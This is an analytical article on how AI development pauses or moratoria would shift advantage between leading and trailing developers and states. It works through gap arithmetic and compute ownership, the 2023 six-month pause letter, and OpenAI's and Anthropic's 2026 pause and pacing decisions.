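# Who gains from an AI pause: effects on leading and trailing developers and states

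## What an AI pause freezes and how that can shift advantage

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to a defined part of AI development, either for a set time or until a condition is met. Companies can adopt one voluntarily, and governments can require one by law or treaty. A 2023 open letter calling for laboratories to stop for six months brought the idea to a wide public, and by the summer of 2026 some leading laboratories were discussing slowing down together.

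Most of the argument over AI pauses is about safety, but a pause would also help some developers and hurt others, because they do not start level. A few companies, nearly all of them American, build the most capable systems at any given time, known as the frontier. Others follow months or years behind. Critics say a freeze would cause entrenchment, making the leader's advantage larger or harder to overturn. Others expect convergence, in which the leader stops, the followers keep going, and the gap closes. Either can happen, depending largely on what the pause stops, and both can happen at once to different kinds of advantage.

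### What goes into a frontier model

Building a frontier model takes compute, data, research and a lot of money. Compute means chips and data centres, and also the amount of calculation they perform. In a training run, many thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs improve. The data used to be mostly text from the internet, but developers now add large sets of exercises with checkable answers and whatever they can learn from their own customers. Research produces the methods for building models, and it also requires chips because researchers test ideas on small models before trying them on a large one. The money comes from investors, a rich parent company, or people who pay to use the last model, so a company with a good product can fund its next one out of sales.

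AI systems now do part of this work. The American company Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

A government, or a group of companies acting together, could ban training runs above a threshold, the construction of data centres, the release of new models, or automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. Each ban leaves different activities untouched. Under a release ban, a company can still use its best model internally. Under a ban on large training runs, its researchers can continue with small ones. Under a ban on new data centres, it can do all of this on the chips it already has.

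Lawmakers usually define training thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations, because operations are easier to count than abilities. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released the following January, took about 6 × 10²⁴, less than one-eightieth as many. The two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so a threshold at Grok 4's level would hardly have constrained Moonshot. Compute thresholds therefore limit capability rather loosely, and they become less effective at limiting it as methods improve.

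### Ceilings, standstills and entry freezes

Who gains from a pause depends less on which activity stops than on how the rule is designed, and most proposals take one of three forms. A ceiling forbids systems above a set level but lets developers below that level advance to it. A standstill stops everyone where they are, so existing gaps remain. An entry freeze blocks new inputs or entrants, such as new data centres or licences, but leaves existing ones in use.

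An entry freeze nearly always involves grandfathering, which exempts what already exists from a new rule. For example, data centres that are already open keep running, but planned ones do not get built. Ceilings can also involve grandfathering, and there it can do more harm to followers. If regulators set the ceiling somewhat below the leader's current model because that model already worries them, but do not make the leader withdraw it, the leader can keep selling a product that the law forbids anyone else to build.

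An entry freeze also removes the threat of newcomers, which can change how incumbents behave. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) gives the example of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. Its laboratories invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but the company kept both off the market for fear they would hurt its existing business. Technologies like these became known after a 1956 antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license its patents. The parallel is partial because AI companies under an entry freeze would still compete with one another, while AT&T had no such rivals.

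### Months, stocks and influence

A company or country can be "ahead" in AI in several ways, and a pause does not affect every kind of lead in the same way.

A lead in AI may mean a lead in capability, meaning that the leader's best model can do things the follower's best model will only manage some months from now. Analysts measure such leads in months, so a leader that stops advancing for a year in a fast-moving field has very little of its lead left.

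A developer's lead can also mean its stock of chips, data, users, capital and staff. Corrigan identifies four chokepoints through which the big technology companies can hold back rivals: computing resources, data, access to models, and the distribution of products to customers. A halt to training loosens none of these. If anything, the leader's position improves for a while, because chips that would have trained the next model can serve paying customers of the current one. But chips age, good researchers get bored and leave, and a company that has borrowed heavily on the promise of better models may suffer more from six idle months than a rival with advertising revenue. Google can therefore probably wait longer than a start-up, even one with a better model.

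The last kind of advantage is influence over the rules. Somebody has to decide where the threshold lies, which tests count and when the pause ends, and the people who know most about frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. A pause creates a good deal of close contact between industry and government, which is how capture tends to start, though such contact is not itself capture. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with White House officials the need for a slower pace. A follower with no frontier model has less to tell those officials and less reason to expect a meeting.

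So a pause can shrink the lead in capability while protecting the other two leads. When it ends, the follower may be close behind in capability, but the leader may still have far more chips, six more months of revenue and a role in setting the conditions for restarting. The leader can use these advantages to regain its lead in capability.

### A worked example

If a pause runs from 1 January to 1 July and a follower is eight months behind the leader when it starts, the follower's best model on 1 January is about as good as the leader's was on 1 May of the previous year.

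If a pause caps capabilities at the leader's January level, the leader stops advancing while the follower keeps improving at the leader's earlier pace. By 1 July, the follower has reached the leader's level of the previous 1 November, and the gap has fallen from eight months to two.

Under a standstill neither moves, and on 1 July the gap is eight months, as it was in January.

If the ceiling from the earlier example covers only large training runs, the leader's researchers spend the six months testing methods on small models, gathering data and planning their next large run, which they start on 1 July. If that research yields six months of progress, the leader soon regains its old eight-month lead. If it yields only three months of progress, the gap settles at five months. Automated research probably makes this rebound larger, because the leader has the better AI system for doing it. Whether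 the pause covers research can therefore matter as much to the follower as how long the pause lasts.

The general rule for the plain ceiling is short. Write G for the gap at the start and P for the length of the pause, both in months. The gap at the end is

max(0, G − P)

which means G minus P, or zero if P is the larger. A standstill leaves the gap at G. If the leader banks r months of progress during the pause, add r to the result, provided that the follower was still climbing when the pause ended. (A follower that had already reached the ceiling could have banked some research too.) There is no equally neat formula for an entry freeze. Everyone goes on training with the chips they have, and the developer with more chips may well increase its lead.

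The leader's advantage cannot fall below zero if the follower must also stop at the ceiling. But if the follower is three months behind and a six-month pause binds only the leader, the follower finishes three months ahead. This arithmetic supports the kind of reason laboratories give for refusing to stop alone.

Some of the formula's assumptions are shaky, including the assumption that the follower keeps up its pace. Chinese laboratories may not be able to do so, because Brookings, the Washington research institution, describes them as short of capital and, because of American export controls, short of chips. Followers also learn from leaders, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Once the leader stops producing stronger models, followers have less to copy, so closing the last two months of the gap could take longer than closing the first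 six.

The formula also holds only if the ceiling is exactly at the leader's level. If the ceiling is four months below that level, a follower that starts eight months behind can close only four months of the gap, however long the pause lasts. Finally, the formula assumes that outsiders know the leader's level. Companies hold unreleased models, so the true gap may be wider than the one outsiders measure.

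### How far behind the followers are

The newest figures, dated 3 December 2026, come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day while no better open-weight model appeared.

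A measure of this sort depends on when the leader first reached the follower's current level, so it would be a bad gauge of a pause in progress. In the worked example, the follower's model of 1 July matches a level that the leader first reached on 1 November. The published lag would therefore still be eight months, even though the follower was only two months from the ceiling. Anyone who judged the ceiling by that number in July would wrongly conclude that it had not helped the follower.

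Estimates for China are somewhat higher. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, the same gap as in the worked example. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model, released in June, about level overall with an OpenAI model from December 2025, a lag of six months.

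In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. American officials and executives had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went too far in declaring it over. A week later, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the leading models managed about half the time.

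The size of the gap depends on the capability being measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, compared with an average of four months for general capability in the first months of the year. Estimates for cyber also differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at narrow cyber tasks as an Anthropic model only four months older.

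The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 91% on a well-known public set of science questions, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but 42% to Opus 4.8's 61% on a private programming test that CAISI built.

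The results below apply the formula to these estimates for a six-month ceiling at the leader's level. They assume that the follower keeps its pace and that the leader builds up no gains to use after the ceiling lifts.

| Follower and source | Gap at the start | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Open models on private tests, *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months | 2–4 months |
| DeepSeek V4, CAISI | about 8 months | about 2 months |
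| Chinese models, average 2023–2025, Epoch AI | 7 months | 1 month |
| Open-weight models in cyber, Epoch AI | 6–7 months | 0–1 month |
| Amazon Ergo, Raschka | just under 6 months | 0 |
| Open-weight models in general, Epoch AI | 4 months | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka | about 3 months | 0 |

By most of these figures, followers could catch up or nearly catch up in half a year. The exceptions are the private-test result and the DeepSeek figure, and private tests are arguably the better guide to real ability. Negotiators over a pause would have strong reason to dispute which figure to use.

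### Who owns the chips

Differences in compute are much larger, and nobody can close them in six months. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the latest date with complete ownership figures, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google is the largest single owner. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, most of it on chips Google designed.

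Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners, according to Epoch AI, and their share has been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth reaching China through Malaysia. Domestic production will not make up the difference soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main hope for domestic AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

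Chinese developers are perhaps three to eight months behind in capability and hold roughly a twentieth of the chips. A ceiling would affect the capability gap, while an entry freeze would leave their share of chips about the same.

The companies that lead in AI capability are not quite the same as those that lead in chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the hardware and shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A freeze on new data centres would make existing ones scarcer, and the companies that rent them out would profit first. Google, which has both the chips and a frontier laboratory, would be better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic.

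Even with no new capacity on the way, laboratories that rent compute could still grow if they had the money to outbid other users of the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top laboratories together probably used under half. Universities and small companies would be the most likely to be outbid.

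### Gain compared with what

Whether a developer gains from a pause depends on the baseline, and people arguing about pauses switch between two. One is the position the developer would have had without the pause, and the other is the position of its rivals.

A pause can reduce a leader's earnings and still strengthen its position relative to its follower. In a hypothetical case, a leader expects to earn $100 billion next year without a pause, and its follower expects to earn $40 billion. With a pause, the leader earns only $70 billion because it has nothing new to sell, and the follower earns only $20 billion because it never gets a product good enough to win customers away. The leader earns $30 billion less than it expected, but it goes from earning 2.5 times as much as its follower to 3.5 times as much.

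Entrenchment and convergence are claims about the second comparison, but a company's own attitude to a pause mostly reflects the first. A leading laboratory's resistance to a pause does not refute the claim that pauses entrench leaders, since the laboratory may be thinking only of the $30 billion. Support for a pause proves little either, because a company that sincerely expects a disaster without one would prefer the smaller income, whatever happens to its rivals.

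Comparing a pause with no pause requires estimating how relative positions would have changed without it. For example, a worldwide freeze on new data centres would hold China's share of AI compute at about 5%, but that share was already shrinking. If it would have fallen to 3% without the freeze, then the freeze would help China, at least in chips, by stopping the leaders from buying more, even though it would appear to entrench the American lead. A pause can have the opposite effect on capability. If a follower was already catching up, as the open-weight developers seemed to be in the summer of 2026, a pause prevents it from narrowing the gap further, so the follower loses out even though the gap stays the same.

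## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought the idea of an AI pause into public debate with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier.

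The institute wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer. If laboratories could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Governments would meanwhile build up AI regulators, track large pools of compute and establish liability for harm caused by AI.

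The pause would have required very few developers to stop any work. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. It suggested defining "more powerful" by the amount of computation in a training run, and conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months.

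So the proposal was a ceiling, and it sat exactly at the level OpenAI had already reached.

### Who stood where in March 2023

Only OpenAI had a model at the letter's limit, which was the level of GPT-4. Anthropic had released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, Google had just opened its chatbot Bard to the public, and Meta had shared a model called LLaMA with researchers in February. The limit would have affected these three companies' next training runs only if they expected those runs to surpass GPT-4.

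Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment on the letter on the first day, while Anthropic commented cautiously. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, signed it.

Elon Musk's signature drew the most suspicion. Musk had helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, and in the spring of 2023 he was setting up a competitor. Accounts differ on whether the company or the letter came first. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, a running report on the 2026 trial between the two sides, puts the signature shortly before the company's incorporation. But AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023) describes a Nevada business filing that lists Musk as a director and gives the founding date as 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter.

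Musk did not announce his AI company, xAI, until 12 July, but by April he had bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2023) repeated. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) alleged that the pause would have stalled OpenAI "while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed the company when he signed the letter, and Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter". Jurors decided the case on timing, finding that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims, The American Lawyer (2026) reported.

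The timing is weak evidence about the letter itself, though it looks bad for Musk. The Future of Life Institute says its staff wrote the text after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that the other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign. However, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Whatever Musk's motives, the letter's wording and the dates are enough to work out what the pause would have done for xAI.

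### Two opposite suspicions

Some critics worried that a pause would protect the leading companies. Kahn quoted one who called a government-imposed pause anti-competitive. In a debate later that year, Quintin Pope opposed any regulation that would concentrate AI in a few big, supposedly safer corporations, according to Scott Alexander's summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Pause For Thought*.

Spinellis (2023), in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that the pause was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give other companies, including the employers of many signatories, time to catch up.

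The wording fits Spinellis's reading much better. A ban on anything above GPT-4 would have favoured the followers, because only OpenAI would have had to stop advancing straight away. The fear of lock-in has some basis in the rest of the letter, which called for laboratories to help write the safety protocols. That role could have given OpenAI influence over the rules long after the six months were up.

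Spinellis wanted a much lower threshold, so that the ban would also cover the companies that needed time to catch up. This would probably have backfired, because the institute had exempted products already on the market. OpenAI could have kept offering GPT-4 while other developers could not train a model to match it. A lower threshold would have treated developers equally only if OpenAI had also had to withdraw GPT-4.

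The institute's staff answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for them to do so.

### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

No developer paused during the six months. The day before they ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reported that the letter had more than 30,000 signatures and now called for regulation. Because development continued, there is a record of how long GPT-4's lead lasted without a pause.

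The best-known public comparison at the time was Chatbot Arena, a website that shows users answers from two unnamed models and lets them vote for the better one. GPT-4 was added in May 2023, and versions of it held the top places until 26 March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook them, according to ForkLog (2024). That was a year and 12 days after GPT-4's release. The Decoder (2024) reported that Anthropic's mid-range model also beat the original GPT-4 and its cheapest one roughly equalled it, but that an updated GPT-4 was back in first place by 12 April.

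Arena votes measure what users like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do. Google's own benchmark figures put its Gemini Ultra slightly ahead of GPT-4 in December 2023, though the public could not use Gemini Ultra for another two months. GPT-4's lead thus lasted between nine and 12 months, depending on how much one trusts a company's own tests. Either way, the institute was right that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

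The ceiling could have reduced OpenAI's lead over Anthropic only by keeping OpenAI from advancing, since nothing in the proposal would have made Anthropic work faster or release Claude 3 sooner. If Anthropic was 12 months behind in March 2023, the gap formula puts it six months behind at the end of September, which is half the original gap. If it was nine months behind, the gap would have shrunk by two-thirds, to three months.

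These are upper limits, because they assume that OpenAI would otherwise have spent the six months making progress that the ceiling forbade. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people in the later debate thought AI companies needed more than six months of preliminary work before their next big training run. If that was true of OpenAI, it could have prepared during the pause, started the run on schedule, and lost no progress to the ceiling.

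The Arena rankings also support this, since OpenAI stayed on top that year by updating GPT-4, without a new generation of model. It is doubtful that the ceiling would have stopped those updates. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. If regulators had measured power by the size of the training run, as the institute suggested, OpenAI could probably have kept refining GPT-4. The most likely effect is therefore much closer to zero than to six months, though only OpenAI knows what it would have trained.

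xAI's position supports the catch-up theory less than OpenAI's lawyers implied. The company was less than two weeks old, had no model of its own, and was much more than six months behind GPT-4. The pause might have narrowed that gap by up to six months, which Musk would no doubt have welcomed, but it could not have closed it.

The ceiling would also not have held the followers back during those six months, since none of them was about to pass GPT-4. But the institute had asked for "at least" six months, and a longer pause could have held them back. A ceiling still in force in March 2024 would have blocked Claude 3 Opus, so Anthropic could have matched OpenAI but not passed it. In the later debate, Matthew Barnett raised the general worry that a pause could drag on, pointing out that some supposedly temporary moratoria, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, became permanent.

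### Catching up within a small group

If the pause had worked as its critics feared, it would have benefited Google and Anthropic, two of the handful of companies involved. That would have done little to reassure people who think too few companies already control AI.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made an objection of this kind. The institute's letter had cited their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". They replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They accused the letter of ignoring harms such as the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency,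 accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Fox Business reported that they supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these (*Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

The four authors were largely right about concentrated power. The letter contains a line against leaving decisions about civilisation to "unelected tech leaders", but none of its proposals would have changed who owned the chips and data or who had the customers. In its FAQs, published the same day as the four authors' statement, the institute listed the concentration of economic power among the harms it took seriously, but did not explain how a pause would reduce it. This doesn't show that a pause would have made concentration worse, only that a smaller gap between OpenAI and Google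 would have meant little to a university, a small company or a member of the public.

### Losing a lead, or saving it

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but according to Astral Codex Ten the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. The signatories had treated that pause as a compromise and wanted something else.

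One problem with a pause on training is that chips keep improving during it, so when it ends, companies can rush to use six months of better hardware all at once. People in the debate mostly disliked this "compute overhang" because a sudden jump in capability is harder to manage than gradual progress. It also affects who gains, since the companies able to buy the most new chips would presumably make the largest jump.

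Nora Belrose objected to pauses for a different reason, arguing that they help less careful developers catch up. Belrose expected governments outside the pause to invest heavily in AI while they had a chance to leap ahead. The researchers who cared least about safety would work for laboratories in those countries, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad. As the outsiders caught up, pressure to lift the pause would grow, so the least cautious countries would in effect decide when it ended. Alexander similarly observed that the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

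The partial answer from supporters of a pause was to stop exporting advanced chips to countries that refused to join. Alexander thought this would slow those countries only a little, and only until their own chips were good enough.

Who is right depends on whom the pause covers and how its length compares with the size of the lead. The institute had asked for all key actors to take part. Even if only the United States had paused in 2023, OpenAI's nearest rivals, which were American, would have had to respect the same ceiling. A foreign developer that was a year behind in March would still have been about six months behind in September. Belrose's argument is therefore not very strong against the pause the institute proposed, but it is much stronger against a long pause or one that begins when the lead is small.

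Supporters of a "surgical pause" accepted much of this and argued that a leader should use its lead just before AI becomes dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. Alexander gave an example in which the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. He argued that the West should then pause for just under two years, to allow as much time as possible for safety work while staying ahead. A leading laboratory could in theory do this alone, and OpenAI had promised something similar.

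Under this arrangement, followers close nearly the whole gap, but the leader restarts just before they would pass it. The leader has to know both how far ahead it is and how close the danger is, and Alexander acknowledged that it might know neither. Supporters suggested being very conservative about both, which shortens the pause.

Unlike money, a lead can be saved for later only by continuing to train better models, which is what the institute wanted to stop. OpenAI kept going in 2023 and Anthropic still passed it on the Arena a year later, so OpenAI lost the lead it might have used for a pause without ever pausing. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind, so a leader that followed Alexander's rule could have paused alone for no longer than that.

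## Leading labs in 2026: pausing alone and proposing to pause together

No lab paused in 2023, so nobody could observe how pausing affects a leading lab. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice halted part of its training while its rivals continued, which provided a small test.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, after a security incident involving its own models and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) Its largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and evaluations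 went ahead. Many other research jobs stayed off until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

So the two weeks understate the delay to the biggest run and overstate the delay to research in general.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes a halt to training, evaluation and tool use by the newest models. Only internal research stopped, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer API kept running. OpenAI also abandoned the training run where the problem arose and planned a new one. On 28 September it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

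Anthropic, the closest rival, did not join in. Days before the August announcement, it had pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But after incidents of its own, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, 北京商报 reported.

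Both companies kept releasing some models, to selected partners first. Rivals' releases during the pauses would be poor evidence of the pauses' effect, because a model released in late August was mostly trained before OpenAI stopped. Any damage would appear months later, when OpenAI is late to release a model because of its pause.

OpenAI's sales did not visibly suffer. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September and used so much computing power that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. OpenAI would probably not have done this if it were losing customers.

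There were still costs. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for whatever it monitors. That extra computing will still be needed after the pause. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went public in November. If safety was the real reason for OpenAI's delay, the delay may matter more to the race than the pauses did, because labs use investors' money to buy chips.

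The two pauses add up to about 25 days. Even if OpenAI had stopped all work on those days, a follower three months behind could have closed only about a quarter of the gap. Public measurements of the gap are too coarse to detect a change that small.

OpenAI showed that a leading laboratory can halt selected training for a few weeks, keep selling, and start again. This is little evidence of how a six-month pause would go, because few customers or researchers leave over a fortnight, and OpenAI had a popular new model to sell between the two pauses. A company that stopped when its best product was ageing would be in a much worse position.

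### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment.

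Anthropic's reason was a form of the convergence argument. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

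This argument is reasonable, but it overstates how much the old promise burdened Anthropic. The promise would have constrained the company little as long as its safeguards kept up, and Anthropic could have ended any pause by finishing the safety work. The promise also gave rivals something to match. Six months after Anthropic withdrew it, OpenAI did more or less what the promise had described. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious of the two.

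### The conditions in Anthropic's June essay

Anthropic had given up on pausing alone, but on 4 June its in-house institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay that set out what a joint pause would require. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without people. Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point, but it thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing first.

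*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out what a joint pause would require. Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides disputes. Anthropic expected that it would pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

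Anthropic dismissed pausing alone, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting any wider deliberation. Whether the front-runner changes depends on how close the next laboratory is and how long the pause lasts. OpenAI's 25-day pause did not obviously change the order of the laboratories, but a six-month pause by a leader with a three-month lead would.

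Losing the lead is bad for the laboratory that held it, but it is bad for everyone else only if the new leader is less careful. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. But every laboratory can believe that its rivals are less careful. Felstead cites an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and others that describes the result as a collective action problem, in which all the laboratories would be better off cooperating but each thinks it should keep going.

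The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a way around this, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everybody else could have access to it. Howard thought that the frontier would then stand still by definition and that power would not pile up in one place. (Howard does not actually want a slowdown. The complaint was that Anthropic kept its best model for its own research while warning about where such research leads.)

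Howard is right about the power, but the frontier would probably keep moving, because a follower could use the best model for research and build a better one. That follower would then lead and have to stop in turn, while the others used its model to overtake it. The leader would therefore keep changing under Howard's rule, perhaps quickly.

Anthropic's own conditions would affect competition differently. The laboratories inside the agreement would stop advancing, but a developer too far behind to count as near the frontier could continue. Without a limit, it would eventually pass them, so a long pause would also have to stop outsiders when they reached the members' level.

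### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison (2026), the signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The statement did not call for a pause.

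That is a request for the ability to pause, and nobody was asking for an actual pause yet. It is impossible to tell who would gain, because the same tools for checking what a lab is training could enforce a cap on development, a complete halt or a slower pace.

The openness probably helped the statement gather support. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement had 1,224 signatures a day after publication and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Within days it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

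On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

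Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the general direction. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, but also accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. These statements are hard to reconcile because the American lead is perhaps three to eight months. If American companies reach a given level 12 months late, they lose 12 months of lead over anyone who did not slow down, whether they halt once or slow down a little each week.

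An extra year is therefore possible only if China slows down too, either by agreement or because it lacks the chips. In November, Amodei (2026) relied on both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combining talks with China and firm export controls. Amodei now called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", a position much less favorable to a pause than the June essay, though the company would still stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Instead of a pause, Amodei wanted legislation with audits, outside evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier.

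### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic made its first proposals while preparing to sell shares. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the June essay came out days after the company reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had just completed two profitable quarters, and was boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf argued that such a company should not set the pace, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

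David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared such capture to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers to get through.

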